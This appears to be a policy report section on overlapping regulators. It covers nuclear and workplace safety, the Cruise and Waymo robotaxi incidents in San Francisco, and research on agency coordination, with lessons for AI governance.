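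The arrangement depends on NRC and OSHA inspectors passing on what they see. An NRC inspector who notices an industrial hazard tells the plant's managers, and if the hazard is serious and they do not control it, the NRC informs OSHA. OSHA informs the NRC of problems such as lax security or badly marked radiation areas. The agreement also provides for each agency to train the other's staff. None of this is legally enforceable, and it works best for hazards that an outsider can recognise. An NRC inspector can see a missing guardrail, but an inspector from either agency who walked past a crane would not notice that its AI had been trained on unsuitable data.

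### Radioactive emissions and the duplication complaint

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to limit hazardous air pollutants from any industry. Congress extended the Act to radioactive materials in 1977, including those the NRC already regulated. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants; Radionuclides* (1989) set limits for a range of facilities, including the NRC's licensees. No member of the public could receive more than 10 millirem a year from a licensee's emissions to the air. A millirem is a unit of radiation dose, and natural sources give the average American about 300 a year.

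The standard covered reactors, fuel factories, hospitals and laboratories. The NRC, or a state acting under an agreement with it, already controlled emissions from all of them, so a hospital would have to satisfy two authorities about the same radiation dose. Some also warned that the standard could harm nuclear medicine. Because of these complaints, EPA suspended the standard and began to reconsider it on the day it was issued.

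Licensees other than reactors were right that the two sets of rules would make them do similar work twice, but the EPA standard also gave the public much stronger protection. The NRC's binding limit on public exposure from these licensees was 500 millirem a year at the time, and the NRC later cut it to 100.

Congress responded in 1990 with an equivalence clause. EPA need not set a standard for a category of NRC licensees if it determines, by a formal rule and after consulting the NRC, that the NRC's programme "provides an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". When EPA tried to suspend its standard for licensees other than reactors while it gathered evidence for this decision, an environmental group sued, and a court ruled in 1992 that the agency had exceeded its authority. The standard took effect for those licensees that November.

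#### What EPA wanted to see

In EPA's *National Emission Standards for Radionuclide Emissions From Facilities* (1995), which withdrew the standard for power reactors, the agency explained that the NRC's rules did not have to match its own. They had to achieve at least the same protection, which EPA judged by two tests:

- Emissions must stay "consistently and predictably" at or below the level that causes a dose of 10 millirem a year.
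- The NRC must be able and willing to make any licensee above that level reduce its emissions.

Reactors passed both tests. EPA calculated the dose around every site with an operating power reactor and found none above 1 millirem a year. It also compared its 1988 data with records going back to 1975 and found that the total dose to the surrounding population had fallen on average, even as that population grew. The NRC's design rules for reactors also kept the expected dose to about 6 millirem.

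EPA knew much less about the other licensees, so it surveyed them. It wanted at least 300 responses from a random sample, enough to establish, with 95% confidence, a dose that 99% of facilities stayed below. EPA's *National Emissions Standards for Radionuclide Emissions From Facilities* (1996) reports that the agency received 367 usable responses and separately studied the kinds of facility most likely to have high emissions. The highest dose was 8 millirem and the median was 0.00069 millirem.

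Those results satisfied EPA at first, and in December 1992 it proposed to withdraw the standard. It then hesitated because, although actual doses were low, the NRC's rules would have allowed 50 millirem a year through the air, subject to a duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. EPA doubted that the NRC or the states could force a licensee that exceeded 10 millirem back below that level. In December 1996 the NRC responded with a rule requiring any licensee that exceeds 10 millirem to report it and take corrective action. EPA withdrew its standard later that month.

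The process took seven years, and for about four of them hospitals and laboratories had to comply with both agencies' rules. Since almost all of them were already far below the limit, the overlap probably did little for public health directly. Its main benefit was giving EPA leverage over the NRC, which tightened its own rules to end the overlap and kept them after EPA withdrew.

### Applying the two triggers to AI

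| | Exercise of authority | Finding of adequate protection |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Workplace safety law, 1970 | Clean air law, 1990 |
| Who switches off the general law | The sector regulator, by acting | The general regulator, after consulting the sector regulator |
| What it takes | Rules on the same working conditions, or a claim to the whole field | Evidence that the sector's programme protects the public well enough |
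| Main weakness | A weak rule or a broad claim can displace better protection | It is slow and needs good data |

Suppose a rail regulator has power over AI that detects obstacles on the track, but has no rules specific to AI. Its existing rules require railways to analyse collision risk. A general AI law requires the system's maker to use representative training images, but the maker included very few taken in snow.

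If the general AI law gave way only to an "exercise" of authority, the regulator's unused power over AI would not displace it, as in Mallard Bay. The effect of the existing collision rules would depend on how a court defined the hazard. If the hazard was hitting an obstacle, the court could decide that the regulator had already covered it, and the AI law would not apply even though nobody had to check the training data for images of snow. If the hazard was a model trained on unsuitable data, the AI law would still apply. The regulator could also try to displace the AI law by claiming authority over all train safety, as the FAA did with cabin crew. Legislators could prevent most of this by specifying that only sector rules on the particular AI hazard displace the general law.

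Under a clean-air rule, the AI law would apply until the AI authority found that the rail regulator's programme protected people well enough. The regulator might meet that standard without any AI rules if, for example, it tested every obstacle detector in snow and could order railways to fix those that failed. A good accident record alone would probably not be enough, because EPA insisted on a firmer rule for the NRC's smaller licensees even though they had a good record.

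The finding is the better trigger for AI, mainly because someone has to examine the sector's protection before the general law stops applying. The EU has used neither trigger for aircraft or reactors. EASA's unfinished AI rules would not have displaced any general law under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, yet the AI Act's main duties already do not apply directly to aircraft. The Commission's draft excludes reactors without any finding about how nuclear regulators examine AI. The equivalence clauses in South Korea and Montana also do not require a study like EPA's.

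### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

EPA could compare the two programmes against a numerical standard of 10 millirem. There is no agreed equivalent for an AI system that drives a train or cools a reactor. An AI authority would first have to decide what adequate protection means for each use, and it would need the sector regulator's knowledge to do so, which would make its finding less independent than EPA's.

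Sampling would also be less reassuring for AI. Emissions at one hospital have little bearing on an accident at another, so 367 hospitals and laboratories gave EPA a lot of separate evidence. If 367 railways use the same AI model, they may all share a fault that appears only in rare weather, and a survey on ordinary days would miss it at all of them. An update could also change the model's behaviour at all 367 overnight, whereas EPA had years of fairly steady data on reactors.

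The benefit of keeping a general law in force also depends on what the authority responsible for it does. OSHA has its own inspectors and detailed standards, and EPA could demand emissions data from any licensee. Under the EU's AI Act, makers of AI for infrastructure assess their own compliance, and most of the technical standards do not exist yet. A clean-air trigger would give the AI authority leverage over a sector regulator only if the AI authority's requirements were demanding enough that companies wanted to be free of them.

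## Driverless taxis in California: several regulators for one autonomous system

In California, one federal and two state regulators have legal powers over the same driverless taxi, and none of them defers to another. The city whose streets the taxi uses has very few powers over it. For workplace safety and clean air, by contrast, Congress set rules for when one agency defers to another.

In the United States, the federal government has long regulated vehicles and the states have regulated drivers. These roles overlap in a driverless taxi because the software is part of the vehicle and also does the driver's job.

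### Who controls what

| Authority | What it covers | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency | Vehicle defects, equipment standards and crash reports | Investigate, order recalls and seek fines |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Testing and deployment of driverless cars | Grant, suspend or revoke permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | Passenger service | Grant or suspend passenger permits and fine companies |
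| City of San Francisco | Streets, police and fire services | Manage traffic and emergencies, with no say over permits |

Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. Unlike European authorities, federal officials don't approve a car before sale, so the DMV's permits are the main check before a driverless car goes into service. The CPUC relies on these permits too. Under its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), a company whose DMV permit is suspended also loses its authority to carry passengers without a driver.

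San Francisco could only ask for stricter conditions. It asked the CPUC to set safety requirements before letting companies expand, and to allow expansion in steps (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney applauds DMV decision*, 2023). In August 2023 the CPUC instead allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour.

### What the Cruise car did

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman on a crossing in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise taxi. The Nissan's driver fled. The taxi braked hard, hit the woman and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles per hour, according to the California DMV's (2023) suspension order.

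California requires driverless cars to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" when something goes wrong. Cruise's cars did this after a minor collision by pulling out of the traffic lane, which was meant to be the safe response. In one case, the software did not recognise that a person was under the car. The car could have travelled up to 100 feet while looking for a place to stop, but it stopped after 20 feet because the software detected interference with a tyre.

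These details come from a review that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. Cruise and its owner, General Motors, had commissioned the review from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The firm's lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors, but no regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that the review left out General Motors' internal discussions. The review is most reliable where it quotes messages that employees wrote at the time, several of which embarrass the company.

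### What Cruise told each agency

By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees, including some who would brief officials that day, knew that the car had dragged the woman. The employees giving the briefings planned to play a 45-second video and wait for questions rather than describe the dragging themselves.

| Agency | What happened on 3 October | When it received or saw the full video |
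|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The video kept cutting out, and Cruise did not mention the dragging. | 3 October, about three hours after the meeting began |
| DMV | Cruise and the DMV disagree about which video Cruise played. Cruise did not mention the dragging. | 13 October |
| CPUC | Cruise telephoned an analyst and did not mention the dragging. | 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire agencies | The full video played without interruption, and officials asked about the dragging. | 3 October, at the meeting |

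The DMV maintains that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees who attended remembered playing the full version, though with connection problems, and a forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Cruise's representative remembered offering to show the video during the CPUC's call, but the analyst denied this in a declaration filed by CPUC (2023).

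The city's agencies understood the crash first, but they had no power over Cruise's permits. A fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and Cruise replayed the video as many as six times. Three days later, *Forbes* reported the dragging, citing the president of the city's Board of Supervisors.

Cruise's first written reports also omitted the dragging. NHTSA required a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" within a day. Cruise left that report to a paralegal who did not know about the dragging, and the lawyers who saw the draft did not add it. The ten-day update omitted it too. Cruise first described the dragging in a report to NHTSA on 3 November, after General Motors urged it to.

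The DMV had its own crash form with space for a description, but Cruise concluded that the form applied only to cars on a testing permit, and this car was on a deployment permit. If Cruise was right, California required a less detailed crash report once a company moved from testing to commercial service. The CPUC required companies to send it whatever reports the DMV's rules required, so any gap in those rules also limited what the CPUC received.

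### Which regulators acted, and when

The CPUC made the first formal request for information, on 5 October, but gave Cruise 14 days to reply. On 16 October NHTSA opened a defect investigation into this crash and three other incidents involving pedestrians. The DMV was the first to take cars off the road. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The DMV's reasons were the car's behaviour after the crash and Cruise's failure to disclose that behaviour.

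Cruise then paused its driverless service elsewhere and recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Fines came much later:

- The CPUC accepted a settlement in June 2024. Claims Journal (2024) reports that Cruise paid $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information. Cruise had first offered $75,000, and a CPUC judge asked it to explain to the CPUC why it should not pay more.
- NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for the incomplete reports. NHTSA's *Consent Order* also required regular reports on software updates, traffic violations and the measures Cruise used to judge its own safety.
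- In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000.

That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's earlier conclusion that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024. NHTSA later closed its defect investigation because Cruise had recalled the software and no longer had driverless cars on public roads.

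### Whether the overlap helped

The overlap helped expose the missing information. The DMV wrote that it learned of the car's further movement only through "discussion with another government agency", which it did not name. NHTSA had the full video within hours, before the DMV did, but lacked the DMV's power to suspend the state permit.

The agencies had no reliable way to share information. NHTSA received the video ten days before the DMV did, and the CPUC learned only on 11 October that the DMV was trying to get a longer version. Separate briefings also gave Cruise more chances to leave something out, because different employees attended different meetings. Regulators could have avoided most of these problems by requiring companies to upload the complete recording of any serious crash to a system that every agency could access.

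A single regulator with an automatic right to the recording would not have needed a tip from another agency, but without that right it might have done worse than several regulators did, because no other agency could have tipped it off. Cruise briefed both NHTSA and the DMV on 3 October, and neither meeting led to a discussion of the dragging.

The proceedings that followed overlapped only partly. The DMV's suspension took the cars off the road, and NHTSA's recall process dealt with the faulty software. The CPUC's case added much less to safety, because the DMV's suspension had already ended Cruise's passenger service when the case began in December, and the fine was small for a company owned by General Motors.

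### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the electricity company PG&E cut off power to roughly 30% of San Francisco. The outages began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked about two hours later, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that 130,000 customers had no electricity at one point. The outage also knocked out traffic signals and mobile networks.

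Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. A car could also request confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to go. Such a check is sensible when one signal is broken, but that afternoon requests came from much of the city at once. Waymo told Smart Cities Dive that there were too many for it to keep up with.

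As a rough example, suppose a company runs 800 cars, each car sends one request an hour, and a remote worker takes 30 seconds to answer. Seven workers can keep up. If dark signals raise the rate to ten requests for every hour of driving, even 20 workers can answer only 2,400 an hour, enough to keep 240 cars moving. The other 560 will be waiting, many of them in the road. Each car might still pass a dark-signal test if it were tested on its own.

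#### The effects on the city

*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's (SFCTA) account of a city hearing in March 2026, gives the fullest figures. More than 1,500 Waymo taxis stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, and in at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve a car by hand. Police officers, firefighters or other emergency workers moved at least two of them. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

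Waymo's cars handled most dark traffic signals successfully. The company counted 7,000 such cases, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), and told Fortune (2025) that most trips under way had finished before it parked the cars or sent them back to depots. The failures still matter, because a stopped car can delay an ambulance carrying a patient.

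Waymo suspended its San Francisco service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. It then announced a software update to give its cars more information about regional power cuts. The CPUC said it was looking into the incident. At the March hearing, Waymo apologised and described better training for its emergency hotline staff, but it would not disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it had for each car. The city could ask for those figures, but if Waymo refused, there was no permit the city could withhold from the company in response.

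#### A gap between the grid and the road

None of the regulators appears to have examined what a whole fleet would do if traffic signals, mobile networks and remote assistance failed together. The DMV's permits mainly concern how a company's cars drive, and NHTSA looks for defects in vehicles. The CPUC concentrates on passengers. After the Cruise crash, its analyst mainly asked whether anyone had been inside the car. Electricity regulation covers preventing power cuts and restoring supply, so it gives nobody a clear duty to check how driverless cars will cope with a power cut.

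The CPUC regulates both PG&E and driverless taxi services, so one agency already had authority over both systems involved in the failure. Combining responsibilities in one agency does not help unless someone there has the job of studying how the systems interact.

In August 2023, several Cruise cars had already stalled and blocked a San Francisco street, and the company blamed a music festival for overloading the mobile network. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of cars stalling after an earthquake, flood or fire. A regulator could reduce that danger by requiring a company to hold an exercise with the city's emergency services before expanding its fleet. The company would cut off its remote workers and show that the cars can still clear the road. For now, San Francisco's transportation authority is using a federal grant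 to develop emergency plans with other agencies and Waymo.

### How the rules changed through 2026

California's AB 1777, a 2024 law whose main duties took effect in July 2026, gives the city's emergency services a more direct role. When a driverless car breaks a traffic law, police can issue a notice to the company, which must pass it to the DMV. Companies must also staff an emergency telephone line. When officials mark an area as closed for an emergency, a company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. That would help at a fire, but a car that has lost its connection may not receive the instruction.

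The DMV also proposed new rules in April 2025. They would cover the qualifications of remote staff and require companies to report incidents in which cars get stuck, which the crash-reporting rules largely miss. They would also let the DMV limit a company's fleet size or operating area, giving it a useful option between doing nothing and suspending a permit. The CPUC has worked on its own reporting requirements as driverless travel has grown. Driverless cars travelled more than two million miles in the three months to May 2024.

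In June 2025 the federal regulator NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order, giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. In June 2026 the US Transportation Department proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles that only software will drive (Popa, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). A month later Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). Dropping the pedal requirement is reasonable because nobody would use the pedal, but it does not establish how well the software must drive.

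The department has begun to address that as well, with work on requirements for how driverless vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Such rules could give every state the same minimum protection. But, as with railways, a federal safety standard generally overrides differing state standards on the same subject, so a weak federal rule on dark traffic signals might replace a stronger Californian one.

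Companies now routinely correct driving software through recalls. A company reports the defect to NHTSA and usually sends the fix to its cars over the internet, which is much faster than calling them into a garage. In December 2025, for example, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because its software could let them pass stopped school buses. But a recall normally begins after something has gone wrong in traffic, and NHTSA does not have to approve the new software before the company installs it.

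As of late July 2026, Congress had not passed a general law on driverless vehicles. That month, San Francisco took its complaints to Washington after Waymo's problems in the power cut and in traffic jams on 4 July (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*). City leaders backed a bill by Representative Kevin Mullin that would set national standards to keep driverless cars from obstructing emergency services (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*).

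### How safe the cars are

In the available data, Waymo's driverless cars have a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) used police crash records, adjusted for unreported crashes, to compare the cars with human drivers in the same cities. The cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used liability claims instead and found 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles. The similar results from two different methods make a large reduction in injuries more believable.

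Both studies had authors from Waymo, and neither covers driving after January 2025. They also combine results from many versions of the software, so a good average does not guarantee that the next update is safe. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison with human drivers. About 1.3 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would probably have caused no more than one or two deaths over the 56.7 million miles in the larger study.

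Crash rates also leave out some of the harm in San Francisco, because they don't count a car that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes without hitting anything. The figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people in ordinary driving, but they are little evidence of how a fleet behaves when the city's infrastructure fails.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has put most of these powers in one statute, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The government will authorise each self-driving vehicle, which must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. A company must take legal responsibility for how the vehicle drives. Companies that operate vehicles with no human ready to take over need a separate licence. After authorisation, the government can demand information, impose fines, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

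Two parts of the Act are relevant to California's problems. Companies and some of their managers can commit a crime by giving false safety information or withholding it, so a company in Cruise's position would have a stronger reason to disclose the dragging. A driverless service that resembles a taxi also needs the consent of the local taxi-licensing authority, which gives cities a power that San Francisco lacks.

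The full scheme is not yet in force, so there is no record of how its authorisation system handles a serious crash. The government plans to introduce it in the second half of 2027, but brought forward the permits for passenger services so that pilots could start from spring 2026. Having a single statute also does not ensure that anyone examines the right hazard. A British authority would prevent jams like San Francisco's only if it made companies show what their fleets do when traffic lights and mobile networks fail together.

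## What studies of agency coordination have measured

A single case, such as the Cruise crash or the dispute over cabin crew, can show that an arrangement failed once, but not how often such arrangements fail. Researchers have studied the wider question using theories of how agencies behave, collections of cases, and counts of rules and costs. A theory can explain why two regulators might both ignore a hazard, but not whether they usually do. Counts can show how common or expensive a problem is only if somebody kept records, and companies record their regulatory costs far more carefully than anyone records the accidents that regulation prevents.

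### Why legislatures share out authority

*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) gives several reasons why the US Congress so often involves more than one agency in the same problem. One is self-interest, since each congressional committee wants the agencies it oversees to get a share of any new power. Lawmakers may also want the expertise of several agencies, or expect an industry to find two regulators harder to capture than one. Sometimes the overlap is unplanned and results from Congress adding new duties to old ones over decades.

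Lawmakers may also give agencies shared authority as a compromise. Suppose the President, the House and the Senate disagree about how strictly to limit car emissions and how far to protect established carmakers. One existing agency would set stricter limits than all three could accept, and another would favour the carmakers too much. If both agencies have a say, they may settle on something close to what the politicians would have agreed. Freeman and Rossi use this model to explain why lawmakers might choose shared authority, but they do not claim that it predicts what agencies will do or that sharing is best.

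The reason for an overlap between agencies affects how easy it is to remove. Congress may welcome help removing an overlap it created by accident, but a committee that fought for its agency's role will probably defend that role.

Freeman and Rossi object to calling all shared authority "redundancy", because agencies rarely do exactly the same work. They distinguish four arrangements:

- Two agencies do essentially the same job, as when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce competition law.
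- Agencies do closely related jobs. The Food and Drug Administration regulates most food, while the Agriculture Department regulates meat, poultry and processed eggs.
- Agencies with different missions have to cooperate, as border police and the managers of federal land do along the Mexican border.
- Several agencies must all approve the same project, such as a power line across federal land.

Merging agencies would remove some duplication in the first arrangement but would help less in the third, because a single agency would still have to choose between catching smugglers and protecting wildlife.

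### Four ways to coordinate

Freeman and Rossi assess the tools for coordination by their efficiency, effectiveness and accountability. The table gives the main trade-offs on those criteria.

| Tool | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | One agency asks another for advice before acting. Some laws require this, and some require the other agency's consent. | It brings in outside expertise at little cost. | An agency can ignore advice, while a consent requirement gives the other agency a veto. |
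| Interagency agreement | Agencies write down who will do what. | They can do it quickly, without a new law. | Courts usually cannot enforce it, and the public may never see it. |
| Joint rulemaking | Agencies propose and adopt rules together. | Companies get compatible rules, and the public can comment on them. | It takes a lot of staff time at the start. |
| Central direction | The President or a White House office settles disputes. | It can end a deadlock. | It depends on the priorities of whoever holds office. |

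They conclude that the benefits of coordination "will frequently be substantial". This is a legal and political judgement supported by real examples, not a measurement.

One of their examples is a joint rule on cars by EPA and NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety agency. NHTSA had regulated fuel economy since the 1970s. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act also covered greenhouse gases, which gave EPA a role. A car's carbon dioxide emissions depend almost entirely on how much fuel it burns, so the two agencies were about to regulate nearly the same thing. California wanted its own limits, and carmakers feared having to design for three sets of rules.

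In 2010 EPA and NHTSA issued a joint rule for cars in model years 2012 to 2016. They shared the technical analysis and set standards that a carmaker could meet with a single national fleet. California agreed to accept cars that met the federal standards. Some differences remained because the agencies worked under different laws. For example, EPA gave carmakers credit for air conditioners that leaked less greenhouse gas, which NHTSA's law did not allow. EPA's target for 2016 was therefore equivalent to 35.5 miles per gallon if carmakers met it through fuel economy alone, while NHTSA's was 34.1.

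The agencies had several advantages that regulators of AI often lack. They could convert one standard into the other with simple chemistry, and both the White House and the carmakers wanted a deal. Coordination is also not a reliable measure of protection. In 2020, under a different president, the same two agencies worked together again to weaken the standards for later models.

In June 2012 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on their procedures, drew on Freeman and Rossi's work to recommend that agencies with related duties adopt policies on coordination, share methods that work, and normally publish agreements that affect the public. Freeman and Rossi also wanted agencies to track the total resources they spend on coordination. Without such records, nobody can tell whether an agreement saved more work than it took to negotiate.

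### When a second regulator catches a mistake

Martin Landau, a political scientist, made the classic case for overlap between agencies in a 1969 article. Engineers add backup parts because they expect some parts to fail, and Landau argued that governments should treat agencies the same way. If a group of AI systems contains 1,000 dangerous faults and a regulator finds 90% of them, it misses 100. A second regulator that is equally good and makes unrelated mistakes would find 90 of those, leaving ten.

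The benefit shrinks quickly if both regulators rely on the same information. After the 737 MAX crashes, for example, it emerged that foreign authorities had largely relied on the US regulator's certification. Suppose both regulators rely on a vendor's file that leaves out 50 of the 1,000 faults, and each also misses 50 of the other 950. Neither will find the 50 omitted faults, and both will miss about three of the others by chance, so about 53 faults remain instead of ten. The second regulator still helps, but much less than its 90% success rate suggests.

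Regulators may also put in less effort because they expect another agency to do the job. Michael Ting, a political scientist, modelled this in 2003 and found that several agencies can be less effective than one if each leaves the work to the others. Overlap was more useful in his model when the agencies' aims differed from those of the politicians in charge. Freeman and Rossi cite the legal scholar Jason Marisam for the more pessimistic view that agencies with duplicate powers most often leave the work to each other.

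William Buzbee, another legal scholar, explained in *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003) how this can leave a hazard unregulated even though many agencies could act on it. A regulator that takes on a difficult problem must supply all the staff time and face all the political opposition, but it shares the credit with others. If it does nothing, it can point out that other agencies had the power to act. People who want protection may not know which agency to press. Buzbee compared the result to a shared pasture that nobody looks after. One of his examples is urban sprawl, which local, state and federal governments all influence but none is clearly responsible for.

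The theory fits the San Francisco power cut well, because several regulators could have asked what a fleet of driverless cars would do if the traffic signals failed. It does not fit the cabin crew gap, which arose because the aviation regulator claimed the whole field for itself and the workplace regulator accepted that claim. The crew had too few possible regulators rather than too many.

*Reorganizing Government* (2019), by Alejandro Camacho and Robert Glicksman, helps to reconcile these arguments by treating overlap and coordination as separate choices. Two agencies can coordinate closely or not at all, whether or not their powers overlap. When overlapping agencies work badly, they may only need to share information, but reformers often conclude that they should remove the overlap. In the Cruise case, a shared system for crash videos would have improved coordination without changing any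 regulator's powers. Camacho and Glicksman also recommend making these choices separately for each task. For example, regulators might pool their research on AI but keep separate powers to stop a dangerous system.

These theories don't show how often a second regulator catches real mistakes, but they indicate what a researcher would need to measure, above all whether the regulators use independent evidence and whether each does its own work.

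### What several regulators cost a company

The broadest measurement of shared authority is in *Regulatory Fragmentation*, a study of US companies by Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025) in the *Journal of Finance*. They used the text of the Federal Register, where federal agencies publish their rules, proposed rules and notices. They concentrated on 1994 to 2019 and used software to sort the text into 100 topics, according to a summary of the method (Kalmenovitz and colleagues, 2026). The software groups words that tend to appear together, so "reactor", "radiation" and "licensee" might form one topic.

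The researchers then estimated how much each of these topics matters to each company. A company scores high on fragmentation if many agencies write about the topics that affect it. *Regulatory Fragmentation*, Volkova's page for the data, includes a separate measure of how much regulation applies to the company. This matters because a nuclear operator with one very demanding regulator has a different problem from a company with ten regulators that each require little.

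Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that fragmentation raises a company's costs and lowers its productivity, profitability and growth. It also discourages new companies from entering an industry and makes small ones more likely to leave. Part of the reason may be that companies hire more people to satisfy the additional requirements. Drexel LeBow's *Regulators and Gatekeepers*, an article from Lowry's university, describes evidence consistent with this.

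The most useful result of these studies for AI law is that inconsistency between agencies matters more than redundancy. A company that has to file the same safety test twice pays for some extra paperwork. If one agency requires the AI to stop whenever a sensor fails and another requires it to keep running, the company may have to redesign the product. Lawmakers could therefore save companies more money by aligning definitions and test methods than by removing duplicate paperwork. The EU's equivalence clause for product laws deals mainly with repeated requirements, so it may leave the more expensive inconsistencies in place.

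The study has limits as a guide to safety regulation. Its data cover companies that file reports with the US financial regulator, which leaves out many small firms and public utilities. Agencies that write about the same topic may be dealing with different hazards, as the nuclear and workplace regulators do when they write about cranes. Companies with complicated businesses may attract more regulators and also have higher costs for other reasons, so it is hard to isolate fully the effect of having more regulators on costs.

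The study also counts the costs of having a second regulator but not the benefits. If that regulator makes a power company replace a dangerous valve, the study includes the cost of the replacement but not the harm avoided by preventing an explosion. Even if every estimate is right, the results cannot show that one regulator would be better for the public than two.

Later work suggests that fragmentation can also benefit investors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets* describes a study of company takeovers in which fragmentation deters marginal deals but also helps screen them, because a buyer willing to deal with several agencies may have a stronger reason for the purchase. This finding is not evidence about accidents.

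### Counting overlapping rules

A council of US agencies has counted overlap more directly in cybersecurity. Congress created the council in a 2022 law to compare the rules that require companies to report cyberattacks. The council found that 22 federal agencies administered 45 reporting requirements already in force, with more planned, according to results the Department of Homeland Security published in September 2023. The requirements differed in what counted as an incident, how soon a company had to report it and what the report had to contain.

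A grid company under attack may have to notify the Energy Department and the industry's information-sharing centre within an hour, while federal rules for railways allow 24 hours. A company that owns both kinds of business would need some staff to work out which deadline applied while others were still trying to keep the intruder away from the controls.

The department recommended a common definition, a standard deadline of 72 hours in most cases, a model form and, if feasible, a single website for reports. It did not suggest abolishing the agencies' separate powers. The count is good evidence of duplication in reporting, but it does not show how many of the 45 requirements apply to a typical company or how much time a single form would save.

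The same 2022 law also ordered the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write another reporting rule. CISA's April 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations and, by CISA's estimate, cost industry and government $2.6 billion over 11 years. Under the law's equivalence clause, a company can skip the CISA report if it gives another agency substantially similar information in a similar time and the two agencies have agreed to share it. The saving therefore depends on CISA negotiating an agreement with each agency. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for its final rule.

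The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, has measured inconsistency more precisely. In 2020 it compared the cybersecurity requirements that four federal agencies placed on states receiving their data. Depending on the agency, 49% to 79% of the requirements conflicted with another agency's on details such as how many failed log-ins should lock an account. This supports Kalmenovitz and colleagues' emphasis on inconsistency, because the agencies wanted much the same protection and differed mostly over settings. A state could often have followed the strictest version of a requirement, but it still had to identify that version and show four sets of auditors that it complied.

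GAO has also looked for overlap across the whole government each year since 2011. Its first report identified 34 areas where agencies might be duplicating each other's work. By 2025 it put the financial benefits of acting on its findings at about $725 billion, including extra revenue as well as savings. That total covers many kinds of spending, from defence to health care, so it is not an estimate of what governments would save by giving one regulator control of reactors or railways.

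Food safety offers more relevant evidence. In 2008 GAO found "inconsistent oversight, ineffective coordination, and inefficient use of resources" in a system with 15 federal agencies. Because the agencies work under different laws, inspectors visit meat plants far more often than most other food factories, even where the risks do not justify the difference. A hazard can therefore get too much attention in one factory and too little in another, which counting agencies or forms would not reveal.

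In 2023 GAO set out eight practices for agencies that work together, including agreeing on the outcome they want, clarifying who does what, sharing information and putting agreements in writing. It based them on research, expert advice and experience with earlier programmes. The agreements between US nuclear, workplace and grid regulators follow several of these practices. But GAO did not test the practices by assigning only some agencies to use them, so nobody knows how much each one helps.

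### Britain's nuclear taskforce

The closest evidence from a sector with dangerous equipment comes from a UK review of nuclear regulation. The government asked John Fingleton, a former head of the country's competition regulator, to lead it in 2025. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) concluded that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, and named fragmented oversight as one of five main regulatory causes. A single defence project can have as many as six regulators, with none in charge.

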